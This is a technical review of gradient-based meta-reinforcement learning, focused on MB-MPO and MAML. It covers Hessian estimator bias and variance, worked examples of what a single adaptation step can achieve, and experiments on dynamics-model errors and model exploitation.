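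$$\nabla^2J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla g\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[R\,g\,g^{\top}\big].$$

The $gg^\top$ term appears because the probability of each trajectory depends on θ. A program that estimates the policy gradient from stored trajectories and then differentiates the result will miss this term, since the stored trajectories are fixed numbers. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this as the main reason standard software produces biased Hessians in MAML.

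A small example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose an episode consists of one action a, drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 0.5, and the reward is always 10. The expected return is then 10 for every θ, so its second derivative is zero. Here $g=4(a-\theta)$ and $\nabla g=-4$, so the term that the program keeps is 10 × (−4) = −40. The missing term averages +40 and would cancel it exactly. Subtracting a baseline of 10 from the reward, a standard way to reduce noise, fixes this case but not others. For example, if the reward is $-a^2$, the true second derivative is −2, but the shortcut with an average-reward baseline gives zero.

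Including the $gg^\top$ term adds noise. In the example, a single sample of the term has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 57, so an average over 100 samples is still typically off by about 6. The noise is worse in longer episodes, because over 200 steps $g$ is a sum of 200 vectors and $gg^\top$ contains 40,000 products, most of which link actions taken at different times.

The inner step adds further error because it follows a gradient estimated from a limited number of rollouts, whereas the objective is defined with the exact gradient. Even if the estimated step is right on average, the outer gradient generally isn't, because the gradient at the average of several points usually differs from the average of the gradients at those points.

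### Bias against noise

Researchers disagreed for several years about which of these errors to correct.

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the original method gave the starting policy no credit for collecting useful data. Their variant, E-MAML, adds a term that multiplies the score of the trajectories used for the inner step by the return after that step:

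$$R(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau),$$

where τ is a trajectory from before the inner step and τ′ one from after it. The added term, here the *sampling term*, makes early behaviour more likely if it leads to a good update, even if that behaviour earns little reward itself. Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML on Krazy World, a grid game in which the meaning of each colour changes from task to task. It learned faster than MAML, although both ended at about the same level. In a set of mazes E-MAML did better than MAML, but methods with recurrent networks beat both. Stadie and colleagues had expected the sampling term to encourage exploration, and they leave open whether it really works that way.

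Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018) object in *ProMP* that E-MAML assigns credit crudely. Its sampling term gives every early trajectory credit for the final return, whether or not that trajectory helped. If the inner step is exact, the full Hessian assigns credit more precisely, in proportion to how well each trajectory's contribution to the inner step aligns with the gradient after the step. They found that the original MAML code for reinforcement learning computed only the $\nabla g$ part of the Hessian and so assigned no such credit.

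DiCE, a method by Foerster and colleagues for differentiating sampled quantities any number of times, was already available as an unbiased alternative. In the ProMP experiments, however, its estimates were so noisy that the policies learned poorly. Rothfuss and colleagues therefore proposed a low-variance curvature estimator. It keeps the products within one time step in the $gg^\top$ term and drops the products across time steps, which are the hardest to estimate. This makes it biased but less noisy. The complete ProMP method, which also limits how far the policies move in each update, learned from fewer samples than earlier meta-learning methods and reached higher returns. *ES-MAML* (2019) argues that the size of the estimator's bias is unknown and that the noise is still a problem. Its method avoids the Hessian by using evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and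 compare the results.

ProMP and MB-MPO share four authors, but the MB-MPO paper doesn't describe a special estimator for the curvature. It mentions only "the Hessian of the policy's log-likelihood", which is the $\nabla g$ part, so MB-MPO probably used the same shortcut as the original MAML code.

Fallah, Mokhtari and colleagues (2020), in *On the Convergence Theory of Debiased Model-Agnostic Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, changed the objective instead of the estimator. A real learner can only take a sampled inner step, so they maximised the expected return after a sampled step. The gradient of that objective contains a sampling term like E-MAML's. They proved that their method, SG-MRL, gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, though that point need not be the best policy. This was the first such guarantee for this kind of meta-learning. On the task of making a half-cheetah run in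 a given direction, SG-MRL scored 580 after one adaptation step, compared with 466 for MAML. On running at a given speed, the two were much closer, and MAML was slightly ahead with three adaptation steps. These experiments used four random seeds and left out the Hessian, so they test the sampling term but not the curvature.

The sampling term contains a sum of scores over all N trajectories in the inner step, so the variance of the unbiased estimate can grow in proportion to N. Collecting more data for the inner step can therefore make the outer gradient noisier. *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2021) derives this result and shows that most existing code computes a biased estimate, whatever its developers claimed. The bias of that estimate shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$, and its variance at least as fast as $1/N$. Using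 the biased estimate looked like a bug, but it may be one reason why the methods worked.

Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, went further and argued that for a sampled inner step, an estimate of the full Hessian adds bias. The constant-reward example makes the point clear. If the actions $a_i$ are already on record, the inner step moves the parameter to

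$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i 40\,(a_i-\theta),$$

and its derivative with respect to θ is 1 − 40α. The value of −40 that was wrong for the exact step is right for the sampled one. The actions do depend on θ, but the sampling term already accounts for that, and the full Hessian would count it a second time. By this reasoning the formula that Fallah and colleagues give for SG-MRL counts it twice, since it has both the sampling term and the full Hessian.

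Much of the disagreement therefore comes from two different objectives. An exact inner step requires the full Hessian, while a sampled one requires the simple $\nabla g$ part and the sampling term. MB-MPO's objective assumes an exact step, but its code takes a sampled one. The difference shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. MB-MPO can reduce it more easily than a method that has to collect every rollout in the real environment, because imagined rollouts take only computing time.

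Even so, a good estimate of the curvature may need more rollouts than MB-MPO uses. In *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026) study the same objective for several agents that train a common starting policy in different environments without sharing their raw data. They trained a small neural network to navigate to different goals, with 10 trajectories for each of the inner and outer gradients, and varied the number used for the full Hessian. With 200 or fewer, training failed. With 1,000, it worked for six of the ten random seeds, and the median return was 1.51, below the 1.73 of the version without a Hessian. MB-MPO's 100,000 imagined transitions amount to 500 trajectories of 200 steps, split across five models. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but judging by these results, a full Hessian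 could have done MB-MPO more harm than good.

Leaving out the Hessian also introduces an error. Beikmohammadi and colleagues prove that the first-order method can settle at a point where the true gradient is of order α rather than zero. On a small grid where they could calculate every return exactly, the full method reached 0.79 after adaptation, the first-order method 0.73, and training that ignored adaptation 0.68. The full method needed more data, and with 8,000 trajectories per agent the first-order method was slightly ahead, at 0.73 against 0.71. The error disappears if all the agents have the same Hessian at the point where training settles. Dynamics models of a single robot are likely to be more alike than agents with different goals, and MB-MPO's α is small, so it may lose little from a crude Hessian. A small α doesn't guarantee this, because the error also depends on how steep and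 how curved the returns are.

### What adaptation should achieve

Clavera and colleagues observe that an accurate dynamics model can be much harder to learn than a good policy. Pouring water into a cup takes a fairly simple movement, but predicting how the water flows is very difficult. They therefore try to avoid depending on accurate models, and propose to "maximize the policy adaptation, instead of robustness, when models disagree". The starting policy should learn whatever the models agree on. Where they disagree, it should stay easy to change so that the inner step can determine the action.

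The objective itself gives some support to this argument. If α is small, the return after adaptation is approximately

$$J_k(\theta'_k)\approx J_k(\theta)+\alpha\,\|\nabla J_k(\theta)\|^2,$$

because a step along the gradient raises the return in proportion to the gradient's squared length. Write each model's gradient as the average gradient $\bar g$ plus a deviation $h_k$, where the deviations sum to zero. Averaging over the models then gives

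$$\frac1K\sum_k J_k(\theta'_k)\approx\frac1K\sum_kJ_k(\theta)+\alpha\|\bar g\|^2+\alpha\,\frac1K\sum_k\|h_k\|^2 .$$

At a policy with the best average return, $\bar g$ is zero, so the objective reduces to the average return plus a bonus for differences among the models' gradients. For a given average return, it therefore favours starting policies at which these gradients point in different directions, as in the example of the opposite pushes.

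Clavera and colleagues use *plasticity* to mean how easily a policy changes, and they measure it by the KL divergence between the policies before and after adaptation. In their toy task, plasticity was highest where the models disagreed most. They expect this effect to fade as more data bring the models into agreement, so caution about early errors should not hold back the final policy. Robust training such as EPOpt would also need less caution as its ensemble narrows, so MB-MPO's advantage over it is clearest while the models are still poor.

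The same reasoning explains how adaptation could reduce model exploitation. The objective rewards an adapted policy for exploiting the errors of its own model. Because the inner step can add this exploitation later, the starting policy needs less of it. Training then discards the adapted policies, except when it uses them to collect real data. Exploitation is useful in that case because the real outcomes correct each model where its predictions are too optimistic. Clavera and colleagues credit this *tailored data collection* with part of MB-MPO's performance.

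The argument has two weak points. First, an error shared by the models tends to shift all the gradients similarly, so it affects $\bar g$ far more than the deviations $h_k$, and the starting policy learns it along with the real dynamics. Second, the objective evaluates only the adapted policies, but the algorithm returns the starting policy, which can perform very differently. On Beikmohammadi and colleagues' grid, the starting policy scored 0.51 before its adaptation step and 0.79 after it. MB-MPO's small inner step should narrow the gap, but the objective doesn't directly require the starting policy to do well in any model.

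Clavera and colleagues also expect the starting policy to fine-tune quickly in the real environment, because it was trained to adapt to several learned models of that environment. They reason that while performance is still poor, the models' predictions will differ widely, so the real dynamics are more likely to fall within their range. This may not hold if the models all make the same large error.

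## What one gradient step can and cannot correct

A gradient step moves a policy towards what works better in one environment, but usually only part of the way. How much it helps depends on the policy's starting parameters, the step size, and how sharply the return changes with the parameters. For a policy with a single parameter, one can calculate the effect exactly.

### A worked example

This example is purely illustrative and does not come from any paper. A policy has one parameter θ, and the ensemble has two dynamics models. The loss in model k, meaning the return with its sign reversed, is

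$$L_k(\theta)=\tfrac12 h_k(\theta-c_k)^2,\qquad c=(0,\,1),\quad h=(1,\,4).$$

Here $c_k$ is the best parameter for model k, and the curvature $h_k$ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. The same parameter error raises the loss four times as much in model 2 as in model 1. The step size α is 0.2.

The gradient is $h_k(\theta-c_k)$, so the inner step gives

$$\theta'_k-c_k=(1-\alpha h_k)(\theta-c_k).$$

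One step covers 20% of the distance to the best policy in model 1 and 80% in model 2. The loss after the step is

$$L_k(\theta'_k)=\tfrac12\,h_k(1-\alpha h_k)^2(\theta-c_k)^2 .$$

This has the same form as the original loss, with $h_k(1-\alpha h_k)^2$ in place of $h_k$. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the best start for adaptation, a weighted average of the $c_k$:

$$\theta_{\text{MAML}}=\frac{\sum_k w_kc_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=h_k(1-\alpha h_k)^2 .$$

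The weights are 0.64 and 0.16, so the starting point is 0.16/0.80 = 0.2. Training for the best average return uses the weights 1 and 4 instead and gives 4/5 = 0.8. Training for the worst case gives 0.667, where the two losses are equal.

| Training objective | θ | Mean loss with no step | Mean loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average return | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.104 |
| Best worst case | 0.667 | 0.22 | 0.076 |
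| Best return after adaptation | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.032 |

The meta-learned policy starts close to the best policy for model 1, because a single step would not reach that policy from far away. After one step, its mean loss is less than a third of the average policy's. Without that step, its mean loss is more than three times as high.

If the two curvatures are equal, the weights are equal too, and meta-learning and average training give the same start. The bonus for differing gradients, derived in the previous section, is then the same at every θ, so it doesn't affect which θ is chosen. With quadratic losses, meta-learning therefore gives a different start from average training only if the models differ both in their best policies and in the fraction of the distance to the best policy that one gradient step covers.

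Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, derive the same weights for linear regression with many parameters. They call a task hard if gradient descent solves it slowly, and show that MAML starts closer to the solutions of the hard tasks. MAML has a large advantage over average training only if the hard tasks are much harder than the easy ones, though not impossibly hard, and their solutions lie close together and far from the centre of the easy tasks' solutions. A test on handwritten characters fits this account. MAML reached 81.2% accuracy on new hard tasks when the hard tasks came from five training alphabets and five test alphabets, and 95.4% when they came from only one of each. Average training stayed at about 45% in both cases.

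An ensemble's models describe the same robot and share much of their data, so their curvatures may be fairly similar. If so, these results give little reason to expect a large gain. But returns in reinforcement learning are not quadratic, and the earlier example of opposite pushes shows a clearer benefit. Suppose pushing right earns 10 in one model and −10 in the other, pushing left earns the reverse, and the policy pushes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The average return is zero for every θ, so training on the average doesn't favour any policy. With α = 0.2, one step from θ = 0 earns about 4.6 in each model. From θ = 3, where the policy pushes right 95% of the time, the average after a step is only about 0.16. MAML therefore favours keeping the policy undecided.

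### When the truth lies outside the ensemble

Now suppose that the best parameter in the real environment is 2, with a curvature of 1, while the models' best parameters are still 0 and 1. Both policies take one step along the exact real gradient. The meta-learned policy moves from 0.2 to 0.56, for a loss of 1.04, and the average policy moves from 0.8 to 1.04, for a loss of 0.46. If the best real parameter is −1 instead, the two losses swap. The adaptation objective guarantees nothing here, and nothing in the ensemble indicates whether the best real parameter lies above or below the models' best parameters.

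A shared error can cause this problem. If it shifts both models' best parameters by the same amount, it shifts all three starting policies by that amount too. With a curvature of 1, one real step corrects 20% of the shift, and ten steps leave about 11% of it. If the real curvature were 12, however, a step size of 0.2 would overshoot the best parameter and nearly double the loss. *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) studies this kind of failure, in which adapting makes a policy worse.

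The same limitation appears in published theory. *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2021) proves a bound on MAML's excess loss on a new task, and the bound includes the distance between that task and the training tasks. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) also observes that meta-learned adaptation relies on training that covers the kinds of variation the robot will meet later.

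### What MB-MPO's returns measure

MB-MPO's reported returns come from the pre-update policy, so they correspond to the "no step" column of the table, where the meta-learned policy does worst. But with MB-MPO's step size of 0.001, the meta-learned start in the example is 0.799, almost the same as the average policy's 0.8. Finn and colleagues used a step size 100 times larger, α = 0.1, in their reinforcement learning experiments.

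MB-MPO's small step can still have a large effect if the returns are sharply curved. With curvatures of 200 and 800 instead of 1 and 4, α = 0.001 would again give a starting point of 0.2. Returns that sum rewards over hundreds of time steps could well have such curvatures, but Clavera and colleagues do not report the curvatures of their returns.

Whatever the size of the step, any benefit in the reported returns must come from changed training, either because the outer step leads to a different starting policy or because the adapted policies collect different real data. Clavera and colleagues found that collecting real data with the adapted policies instead of the pre-update policy improved performance by 12% on the half-cheetah and 11% on a simulated two-legged walker.

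On the half-cheetah, learning was steady with the inner step (α = 0.001) and unstable without it (α = 0). This is good evidence that the inner step helps training, but it doesn't show how. Setting α to 0 makes all the adapted policies identical to the starting policy, which removes the varied data collection along with the adaptation objective.

Clavera and colleagues expect the policy to fine-tune quickly in the real environment. This would be a test-time benefit, but none of the three questions they designed their experiments to answer is about it. A direct test would measure the policy's real return before and after a gradient step on real data, and compare the gain with that of a policy trained to perform well on average across the models.

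*METTA* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a different agent, which updates a memory during each episode. Switching these updates off at test time sharply reduced performance on a maze task where the agent has to gather sparse evidence as it moves, so the benefit there did not come from training alone.

In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, Atamuradov (2025) tested MAML with TRPO, the combination that MB-MPO uses, on varied tasks for a simulated robot arm. One gradient step consistently lowered the policy loss, but this loss is used only to compute gradients and need not follow the return closely. Final success rates were 21.0% on the training tasks and 13.2% on new ones. On some tasks, a second or third step lowered the return, which Atamuradov attributes to training the policy to adapt in exactly one step. Transfer was also hard to predict. After practising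 opening doors and closing drawers, the robot closed doors 42% of the time but opened drawers only 4%.

### Rapid learning or feature reuse

A network may do well after a gradient step because the step greatly changes what it computes (*rapid learning*), or because its earlier layers already extract useful information from the input, called features, and hardly change during adaptation (*feature reuse*). In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) investigated which explains MAML's success.

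Raghu et al. (2020) trained image classifiers with MAML, then froze every layer except the last during adaptation at test time. With one labelled example of each of five classes, accuracy barely fell, from 46.9% to 46.3%. With five examples of each, it fell from 63.1% to 61.0%. They concluded that MAML succeeds mainly through feature reuse, and proposed a simpler method called ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), whose inner step changes only the last layer in both training and testing.

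ANIL also worked in reinforcement learning. When a half-cheetah had to run in a given direction, ANIL's average return was 363, against 170 for MAML. ANIL did slightly better at running at a given speed, and the two were about equal at moving a point to a goal. These averages come from only three random starts, and the tasks differed in their rewards, not their dynamics.

MAML's policies may still need to adapt. ANIL still adapts the last layer, which in a policy directly determines the action, so changing it could turn a push to the right into a push to the left. Raghu and colleagues also removed the last layer without losing accuracy, but only in image classification, where the network still identified each new image by comparing it with labelled examples from the same task.

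Another of their experiments is closer to MB-MPO's situation, because it tests whether an inner step in training is useful even if the network hardly changes at test time. They compared features from different training methods. MAML's features gave 48.4% accuracy, but training on all the tasks together without an inner step gave only 26.5%, less than the 32.9% of an untrained network. The gap was probably so large because the same output can stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in another, which gives joint training contradictory labels. A push to the right is the same action in every dynamics model, so training a policy on its average performance across the models does not have this problem.

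Later work has only partly revised the conclusion about feature reuse. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes results for BOIL, which reverses ANIL by adapting the earlier layers and freezing the last. BOIL did better than MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset, so feature reuse may be enough for familiar tasks but not for unfamiliar ones. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes MAML as learning good features rather than an initialization that adapts rapidly.

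Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi (2026) argue in *From Trajectories to Instructions* that the real learning in MAML happens in the outer loop, and they replace the inner gradient step with a change based on a written instruction. This works when someone can describe the task, but a robot with several plausible dynamics models has no instruction identifying the correct one.

### Fine-tuning against meta-learning

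If good features matter most, ordinary training followed by fine-tuning might do as well as meta-learning. Gao and Sener (2020), in *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning*, ran the comparison most relevant to MB-MPO. They trained some policies with MAML and others for the best average return, using the same amount of simulated experience for each method, and tested them on new tasks after zero to five gradient steps. The eight simulated robot environments included a hopper and a walker whose physical properties varied.

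Average training was better or about as good in most environments, including the two with varying dynamics. MAML was better on two others, the half-cheetah with varying target speeds and the ML10 arm tasks, but only after enough training and at least one adaptation step. Gao and Sener attribute these results to a trade-off, in which MAML's objective is closer to how the policy is later used but is harder to optimise. Under the known bounds, the number of samples needed to bring the gradient below a small value ε is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$ for MAML and $1/\varepsilon^4$ for average training. The larger number matters less for MB-MPO, because imagined rollouts need no new data from the real environment.

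*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compared fine-tuning with three meta-learning methods, including Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML, on harder, image-based tasks. In the game Coinrun, ordinary training on many levels followed by fine-tuning learned new levels fastest and reached the highest scores. The same approach matched Reptile on robot-arm tasks, and on Atari games even training from scratch was competitive.

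These results provide little evidence about a single gradient step, because the policies had 2 million time steps to adapt to each Coinrun level and 100,000 to adapt to each Atari game. An initialization designed to adapt in one step may have lost its advantage after that much training. Mandi and colleagues also deliberately excluded changes in dynamics, because they consider adapting to variations of the same task an easier problem.

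In image classification, whether ordinary pretraining or meta-learning works better seems to depend on how varied the tasks are. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) found pretraining slightly better on datasets with little variety. On more varied datasets, MAML did better in 18 comparisons and pretraining in 6. Models of a single robot seem closer to the low-variety case, especially once they have been trained on plenty of data. *Bridging Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning* (2021) proves that, in sufficiently wide networks, joint training and one form of gradient-based meta-learning lead to similar predictions on new tasks, but MB-MPO's policy network is small, so the proof probably has little bearing on it.

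Meta-learning sometimes improves on ordinary joint training. In *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining*, Bryan, Muir and colleagues (2026) predicted how the brains of two macaques would respond to stimulation with light. They trained the same network on earlier recording sessions, using either first-order MAML or joint training, and then adapted it to new sessions. With 1,000 examples from the new session, the model explained 39.7% of the variance after MAML and 34.5% after joint training. A model trained only on the new session explained 16.7%.

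MAML's advantage did not extend to avoiding the worst failures. The model explained less than 15% of the variance in 7 of 40 sessions with either kind of pretraining, compared with 18 without any. Most of the protection against these failures therefore seems to come from learning on earlier sessions, not from MAML. The comparison does not completely isolate the training objective, though, because the inner loop ran until it converged instead of taking a single step, and the two methods adapted differently at test time.

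Some current work on robots fine-tunes policies without meta-learning. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a legged robot's policy first learns in simulation. Recordings from the real robot then update a dynamics model, and the policy continues training inside that model with PPO, with no further real experience. The recordings can reduce an error in the original simulator, which no choice of starting policy can do. But the policy may still learn to exploit any errors that remain in the updated model.

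## What the experiments with wrong models showed

### Adding errors on purpose

Clavera and colleagues tested MB-MPO's defence most directly by deliberately making its models worse. They trained MB-MPO and ME-TRPO on the half-cheetah, with five dynamics models and episodes of 100 steps, and added random noise to every next state the models predicted. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean b, which acts as a constant offset. In each iteration, every model received a new b, drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum, $b_{\max}$.

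MB-MPO consistently did better than ME-TRPO. With $b_{\max}$ at 0.5 or 1.0, ME-TRPO failed to learn, while MB-MPO still learned to move forwards. Moving forwards is a weak standard, since any positive forward speed meets it.

Because $b$ is never negative, the models share most of the added error. Suppose $b_{\max}$ is 1 and the five offsets are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The shared part is their average, 0.5, and each model's individual part is its difference from that average. Over many draws, the shared part accounts for 80% of the mean squared offset, whatever the value of $b_{\max}$. The shared part also changes little between iterations, because the average of five new draws is typically within about 0.13 of 0.5. MB-MPO therefore learned something useful despite a large shared error that persisted across iterations.

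This shared error was mild, however, because the offset was the same in every state and for every action. In Kurutach and colleagues' version of the task, the half-cheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large forces. An offset of 0.5 in the predicted speed adds 0.5 to the reward at every step whatever the policy does, so the policy gains nothing by trying to exploit it. The offset does harm indirectly, by carrying imagined rollouts into states that the real robot would not reach. A structural error, such as the one caused by missing foot contacts, varies with the state and action and can make a bad movement look better than a good one. It also persists, whereas each model's own offset here lasted only one iteration.

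ME-TRPO and MB-MPO differ in more than adaptation, which makes the result harder to interpret. ME-TRPO picks a new model at every step, so each rollout mixes the five offsets. If the offsets simply add up over 100 steps, an ME-TRPO rollout in the example ends up off by about 50, give or take 3. An MB-MPO rollout stays in one model and ends up off by 10 in the best model and 90 in the worst. MB-MPO therefore trains partly in a model that is not badly distorted, while ME-TRPO never completes a rollout in one. This difference alone might explain the result.

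Running MB-MPO with α = 0 on the same offsets would separate the two explanations. Another test would be to draw b between $-b_{\max}/2$ and $b_{\max}/2$. The offsets would be just as widely spread but would average zero, so any difference from the original test would be due to the shared part of the offsets.

Experimenters do not choose the model errors that arise on a physical robot. In *Asynchronous Methods for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Clavera and colleagues (2019) trained a PR2 robot with a version of MB-MPO that collects data, fits models and improves the policy in parallel. The policy set the torques of the seven joints in one arm ten times a second. Within ten minutes of running time, the robot learned to reach a given position, fit a shape into its matching hole and stack one Lego block on another. MB-MPO can therefore cope with the errors that arise on at least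 one real arm. The researchers did not run the robot without the inner adaptation step, so they did not test whether adaptation was responsible.

### Switching adaptation off

In a closer control, Clavera and colleagues set α to 0 and left the rest of MB-MPO unchanged. They used the half-cheetah, with three random seeds and episodes of 1,000 steps, long enough for small prediction errors to build up. With α = 0.001, all three runs rose steadily to the maximum performance. With α = 0, one run learned properly, one got stuck at mediocre behaviour, and one lost good behaviour it had already learned.

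With only three runs of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. All three runs with adaptation succeeded, as did one of the three without it, and four successes spread at random over the six runs would include all three with adaptation one time in five. The way the runs failed is more suggestive than the count, because the policies unlearned good behaviour during further training, as one would expect from model exploitation.

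The version without adaptation is also a weak baseline. It keeps the same model for a whole rollout instead of switching at random as ME-TRPO does, and Kurutach and colleagues found that keeping one model can lead to overfitting. It also lacks ME-TRPO's 70% rule and presumably takes the standard 30 outer steps before each return to the real environment. Kurutach et al. found that a fixed number of policy updates works well only if the number is well chosen. Thirty steps may suit MB-MPO with adaptation but be too many without it.

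The result also contrasts with Gao and Sener's finding that training without adaptation did about as well as MAML, or better, on robots whose physical properties varied. They trained and tested their policies in the same simulators, so there were no learned models to exploit or to improve with new data. If the inner step does help MB-MPO, the benefit probably comes from how the policy and its learned models interact.

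Clavera and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to regularisation, meaning that the inner step restrains what the policy can learn from any one model. They cite Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, who analysed what MAML optimises when the inner step is small. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be gradients estimated from two separate batches of data in the same task. The return on batch B after a step based on batch A is approximately

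$$J_B(\theta+\alpha g_A)\approx J_B(\theta)+\alpha\,g_A\cdot g_B .$$

This is the small-step approximation from before, except that the two gradients come from different batches. The bonus is large when the gradients point in similar directions. A step that helps on one batch then also helps on the other, which Nichol and colleagues call generalisation within a task.

This kind of generalisation is the goal in image classification, where a classifier has to label new images after seeing a few examples. In MB-MPO, both batches consist of imagined rollouts from the same dynamics model, so the bonus favours updates that carry over to other rollouts in that model. A consistent mistake in the model produces consistent gradients, just as a correct prediction does. The regularisation may therefore make training less sensitive to sampling noise, but it gives no particular protection against a model's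 systematic errors.

The same paper has an example where training without adaptation is useless. A network has to fit a sine wave of unknown height and phase from ten points. The waves average to zero over all possible phases, so a network trained without adaptation learns to output zero everywhere. A network trained with MAML also starts out close to zero, but fits a new wave well after 32 gradient steps. Five models of the same half-cheetah don't cancel out like this, so a policy trained on them without adaptation can learn much more.

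Clavera and colleagues also varied the inner step size, the number of models and the number of outer steps between rounds of data collection in the real environment, using the half-cheetah. Policies trained with an inner step again did significantly better than those trained without one (α = 0), which makes it less likely that the earlier result was luck. More models and, up to a point, more outer steps also improved performance, but each increase helped less than the one before and took more computation.

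### Where adaptation changes the policy

Clavera and colleagues examined the trained policy on their toy task of moving a point to the centre of a square. The square runs from −2 to 2 along each axis, and the point can move at most 0.1 along each axis per step. The reward is minus the squared distance to the centre. An episode lasts 30 steps, which is enough to reach the centre from any corner.

After 50 iterations, the researchers mapped the models' disagreement and the policy's plasticity (the KL divergence that the adaptation step causes) across the square. Both were low near the centre, where most of the data came from, and higher farther out. They describe the correlation between the two as strong and found it throughout training and under different settings.

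KL divergence measures the size of a change and ignores its direction. For a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, a change in the mean action from μ to μ′ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{(\mu'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the point is to the right of the centre and the pre-update policy moves it left by 0.05 on average, with σ = 0.05. One adapted policy moves it left by 0.1, which is the best action, and another leaves it where it is. Each differs from the pre-update policy by 0.05, which gives a KL divergence of 0.5. The two therefore look the same on the map, even though the first policy has improved and the second has got worse.

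The missing check would be easy in the toy task because the best direction is known everywhere. One could measure whether each adapted policy turns towards the centre or away from it. A more realistic task would require comparing real returns before and after the adaptation step.

Distance from the centre may also explain some of the correlation. A step of 0.1 towards the centre raises the reward by 0.39 from a distance of 2, but by only 0.01 from a distance of 0.1. Actions near the edge therefore tend to have more influence on the policy gradient, and the inner step might change the policy more there even if the models agreed. Collecting most of the data in one corner would test this, since disagreement would then be low far from the centre.

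Even if disagreement does cause plasticity, it won't help with errors that all five models share. The models disagree little where they make the same mistake, so the policy would be hardest to change where it needs correcting.

A policy-gradient step may also be a poor way to find the right update direction when the dynamics change. In *NoRML*, Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019) consider MAML less effective for changes in dynamics than for changes in reward. Their tasks include a cart-pole with a biased sensor and a half-cheetah with wiring errors. MAML's inner step uses the rewards that follow actions, although a wiring error shows up directly in how the robot moves. NoRML therefore replaces the reward in the inner step with a learned function of the state, action and next state. It also learns a fixed shift to add to the parameters at each adaptation, so that the exploring policy can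 differ more from the adapted one. Yang and colleagues report better adaptation than with MAML, often from a single trial. They trained on different environments rather than different models of one environment, but MB-MPO's inner step relies on the same kind of reward signal as MAML's.

### Collecting data with the adapted policies

Each adapted policy tends to exploit the errors of its own model, so running it in the real environment produces data where that model predicts better outcomes than really occur. Each round has 20 real episodes, so if the five policies share them equally, each policy collects four episodes of such data about its own model.

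Clavera and colleagues found that collecting data with the adapted policies, rather than the pre-update policy, gave gains of 12% on the half-cheetah and 11% on the walker. Their comparison changes only the source of the data, whereas setting α to 0 also removes the adaptation objective. The gains are modest, and the averages may cover as few as three seeds, but the results are similar on both robots.

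These results may also help to interpret the runs with α = 0, which lacked both the varied data and the adaptation objective. If varied data account for only about a tenth of the performance, losing them would not easily explain why runs got stuck or unlearned good behaviour. The comparison is rough, because those episodes lasted 1,000 steps, while the standard length was 200.

Varied data can also help without meta-learning. Zhang and colleagues modified ME-TRPO to collect one real episode after every few policy updates, instead of collecting all the episodes after finishing the policy. The data therefore came from policies at many stages of training, and the modified version needed less real experience on the same two robots, the half-cheetah and the walker. In a second modification, they alternated policy updates with model updates, so the policy never trained for long on the same model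 errors. This also improved learning, which the researchers attribute to less overfitting.

Neither change involves an inner step, so varying the policies or the models they train on may provide part of MB-MPO's benefit more simply. Clavera and colleagues argue that the adapted policies can collect data where each model is weak, while a single policy trained to work across all the models can't. This seems right for individual errors, but the experiments don't show how much this targeting adds to the benefit of varied data.

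An agent can also look for weaknesses in its models directly by going where they disagree. Kurutach and colleagues suggested this as future work for ME-TRPO. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta built an agent whose only reward is disagreement among its models in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019). They tested it in Atari games with added randomness, in simulated environments and on a real robot that learned to interact with objects. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) trains an exploration policy in a similar way inside a learned model. As the agent collects data in one area, the models' predictions there converge, the reward shrinks, and the agent moves on.

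Seeking disagreement between the models and seeking predicted reward uncover different errors. Suppose all five models overestimate the return from a hard shove by about 5, so they nearly agree. For a gentle push, their estimates are right on average but differ by about 3. An agent that seeks disagreement will try the gentle push, which corrects the models' individual errors but leaves their shared error about the shove undiscovered. An agent that seeks predicted reward tends to try the shove and finds that it returns less than predicted.

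### How far new data can remove shared error

The inner step uses only imagined rollouts, so it can't reveal an error that every model makes. Real data can, if some policy visits the states where the models are wrong. The adapted policies have no special advantage in the shove example, though, because all the models predict that the shove will work. The pre-update policy would therefore try it too, as would a policy trained by ME-TRPO. Both methods regularly return to the real environment, and this corrects shared errors that make an action look better than it is. The adapted policies mainly add a search for errors specific to individual models.

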